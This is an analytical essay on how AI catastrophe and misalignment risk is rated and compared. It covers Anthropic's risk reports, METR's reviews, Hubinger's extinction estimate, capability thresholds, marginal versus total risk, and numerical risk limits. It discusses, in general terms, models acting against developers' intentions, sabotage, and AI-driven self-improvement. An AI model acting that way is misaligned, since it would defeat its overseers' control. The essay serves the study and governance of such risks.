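Anthropic publishes ratings of the risk from *misalignment* (roughly, a model acting against the aims or rules its developers intended). In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from the models deployed that summer as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave almost the same rating to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In its next report, Anthropic still rated the risk "very low", but higher than before. In the August report, it raised the rating to "low" for the models that existed on July 15.

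Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

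In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, Fortune (2026) reported. He considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*.

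These statements use different denominators. Anthropic and METR judged one company's models at one date. Hubinger's 10% covers a decade and includes systems that nobody has built. If the chance of extinction from AI were 1 in 10,000 in the first year and doubled every year, it would reach about 5% in the tenth year and total about 10% over the decade. About half of that total would come from the last year, so someone who assessed only the first year's models could reasonably call their risk low.

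Hubinger, who had been an internal reviewer of the 2025 pilot report, saw no conflict between the two judgments. But compatible judgments can still be wrong. "Low" could be too optimistic, and 10% could be far too high or too low.

METR's reasoning also limits how long the July rating is useful. If the models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to cause great harm, the rating is weak evidence about the safety of a more capable successor. There would be more reason to expect the next model to be safe if METR had agreed because of strong safeguards.

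Some evidence already exists on the path that worries Hubinger. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress is met if progress runs at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, and automated research is a plausible cause. In the company's example, if progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, twice the rate means multiplying it by 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning, so crossing it would be compatible with low risk in July and much higher risk soon afterwards.

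Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

A percentage without a stated time period is even harder to use. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes researchers' odds of AI catastrophe as "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". If one researcher's 10% refers to extinction by 2036 and another's 20% to any global disaster this century, the researcher with the lower number could be the more worried one.

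### The units in safety frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks posed by "a model or system" would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Most of the resulting frameworks define these thresholds by capability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, sets one at the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A capability threshold has no denominator, which makes it easier to test, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

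The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also centers on the model. A company that signs it must write a safety framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a report covering the model's whole life. The company sets its own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and may express its estimates in words or numbers. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe per model, per year, or for all companies together. Ten companies could therefore each meet their own standard without anyone adding up the risks.

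Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that small groups "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe with a model's help. "Significantly" could refer to a relative or an absolute increase. When the original risk is tiny, an increase can be large in relative terms but small in absolute terms.

Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", and all deployed models together are a better unit than one model. But the overall ratings are words, so readers can't add three "very low" risks to see whether the total is "low". Mowshowitz, who would be inclined to choose "medium" for the July models, notes that Anthropic has no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium".

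### Risk added to existing models

Companies sometimes judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a world that already has other models. The argument for this baseline is that withholding a model can prevent only harm that would not have happened anyway. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's chatbot, withholding a new one protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits.

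Anthropic applies a similar argument to whole companies. In earlier versions of its policy, it committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

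Measuring only the risk that one model adds to the risk from other available models lets several companies excuse each other. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and an attacker needs only one. Each developer can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the risk, although withdrawing both would remove it. This marginal risk is the relevant figure for a decision about one release, but a regulator who can restrict both models needs to know the total risk they create together.

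Small increases in risk can also go uncounted when each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 0.1%, and a rule allows each new model to raise it by up to a tenth of its current level. If every model raises it by the full tenth, they all pass, but after 25 releases the chance is about 1.1%, nearly 11 times where it started.

A fixed baseline prevents a company from treating last year's dangerous model as normal. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world with only the best models of 2023. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021.

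The added risk should also include a model's effect on competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that others copy its models' abilities by training on the models' answers, and that its success attracts investment into the field. A model could therefore add little danger through its own use but still lead competitors to build more dangerous models sooner.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for reporting both absolute and marginal risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance center GovAI, accepts that being honest about constraints is better than keeping promises a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Critics have also complained that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario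 Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The new policy describes the total risk better, but it leaves no company responsible for keeping that total low.

### Numerical limits

Some researchers want AI developers to state a maximum acceptable risk in numbers, as nuclear regulators do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes expressing it as a probability and severity of harm per unit of time, then deriving warning signs and required safeguards from it. Somebody would also have to divide a worldwide limit into limits for companies, as regulators did with Concorde's failure conditions.

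The main objection is that the probabilities are too uncertain. In its August report, Anthropic makes a rare attempt to estimate one, the probability of an attack or accident with a novel biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. According to Mowshowitz, the company gives a 1% to 10% chance that each threat actor makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that a successful weapon is used or escapes.

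Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 per actor, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. With ten threat actors, these figures match Anthropic's overall range of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. With 30 actors, the high end would be about 3 in 50 instead of 1 in 50. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release.

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 400. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade would fall inside the range, so the estimate couldn't show whether the world meets that limit. It could still show that the risk is above a limit of one in a million and below a limit of 1 in 10.

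The high end of the estimate is hard to see as "low". It is equivalent to 1 in 500 per year, ten times the frequency HSE would tolerate at one site for an accident that kills 50 people. Anthropic says that a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. A 0.2% chance of something ten times as bad would imply twice as much. The estimate covers the risk for the whole world, not just the share caused by Anthropic's models.

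Another problem with very low estimates is that the argument behind them may be wrong. Suppose a company's analysis puts the risk from a model at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw and the risk is actually 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possible flaw. Anthropic made a similar adjustment without numbers when it argued that its evidence probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

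Outside reviewers can find flaws in a risk estimate without producing a better one. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It found that a staff survey behind the claim was too small to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based its agreement on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

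*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a compromise in which companies use numerical risk limits to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without more safeguards, then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. This seems sensible while the probabilities are so uncertain, since testers can measure a capability more reliably than the chance of a catastrophe.

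Using thresholds to limit risk works only if companies don't change them when a model reaches them. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, to match the danger more closely, and Mowshowitz expects any leading company to change a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If a company had published the probability its threshold was meant to enforce, outsiders could at least ask whether the new threshold allows more risk than the old one.
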